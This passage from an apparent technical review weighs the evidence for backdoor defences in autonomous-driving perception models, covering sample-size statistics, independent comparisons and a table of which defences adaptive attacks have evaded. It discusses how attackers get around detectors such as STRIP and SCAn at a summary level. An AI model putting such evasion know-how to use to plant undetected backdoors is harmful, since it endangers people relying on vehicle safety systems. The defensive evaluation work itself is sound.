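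The same calculation applies to false alarms. In most of Wang and colleagues' tests, DistScan flagged none of 18 clean models, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

Physical tests often have even fewer trials. MOBA's success rates from three viewing directions match 11 successes in 12 trials, 8 in 9 and 27 in 28. For 8 in 9, Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 56% to 98% for the true rate. The samples are too small to show whether the attack depends on viewing angle.

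Recording more frames of the same car adds less information than it seems to. If a tester films 10 approaches with 50 scans each, and results within an approach have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 scans are worth

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 20

independent trials. Repeating the approach with other cars, on other days and at other angles is much more useful than recording for longer.

### Independent comparisons

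Abad and colleagues tested defences for image classifiers in more than 3,000 experiments, using five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. They found that the best defence depended heavily on the dataset. On ImageNet, a data-screening method called Metasift kept clean accuracy at 66–80% with an ASR of at most 1%. On CIFAR-100, it cut clean accuracy to about 9–13%. The ranking could change again on driving data.

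Results can also differ sharply when someone other than the designer tests a defence. Jin and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) below 1% in most of their scenarios for incompatibility clustering. When Abad and colleagues tested the same method on CIFAR-100, ASR averaged 56–95%, depending on the poisoning rate. They used default settings and concede that this probably underestimates several defences. They also did not adapt their five attacks to each defence, so their comparison does not rank the defences against adaptive attacks.

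*TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks on classifiers can blur the entropy difference used by STRIP and the feature groups used by SCAn. They can also evade TeCo, which checks how consistently a classifier responds as image corruption increases. These results come from the developers of a competing defence, who had an interest in showing that older methods fail.

Public benchmarks do not replace testing against an attacker who knows the defence. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that most of them, including TrojAI, change little after release, so a defence tuned to one round can appear more robust than it is.

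The table lists the main defences, the data used to test each one, and whether anyone has tried to bypass it. All the known adaptive tests on camera detectors were run by the designers of the defence being tested. Nobody appears to have run an adaptive backdoor test on complete LiDAR scans or a fusion model, so there is least evidence for the two settings closest to a real vehicle.

| Defence | Data type tested | Adaptive backdoor test | Who ran it | Outcome |
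|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label audits | Driving images and LiDAR scans with accidental errors | None known | – | – |
| AutoDetect | Everyday photographs, vehicle images | None known | – | – |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Image classifiers | Yes | Qi and colleagues; Tan and Shokri | Evaded |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Image classifiers | None known | – | – |
| Fine-pruning | Classifiers, traffic-sign detector | Yes | Its designers; later attackers | Mixed |
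| Adversarial fine-tuning | Camera detectors | None known | – | – |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Image classifiers | Covered by a proof | Its designers | Holds within its limits |
| ODSCAN | Camera detectors | Yes | Its designers | Mixed |
| DistScan | Camera detectors | None in the main experiments | – | – |
| STRIP | Image classifiers | Yes | Its designers; later attackers | Evaded |
| Detector Cleanse | Camera detectors | None known | – | – |
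| TRACE | Camera detectors | Yes | Its designers | Evaded at some cost to the attack |
| ODPure | Camera detectors | Yes, trigger appearance only | Its designers | Partly evaded |
| Outlier removal | Single-object point clouds | Yes | Xiang and colleagues | Evaded |
| CloudFort | Single-object point clouds | None known | – | – |
| Rotating or mirroring scans | Complete LiDAR scans | No, adversarial attacks only | Zhang, Hou and Yuan | Little benefit left |
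| Camera–LiDAR consistency checks | Driving data | No backdoor test known | – | – |
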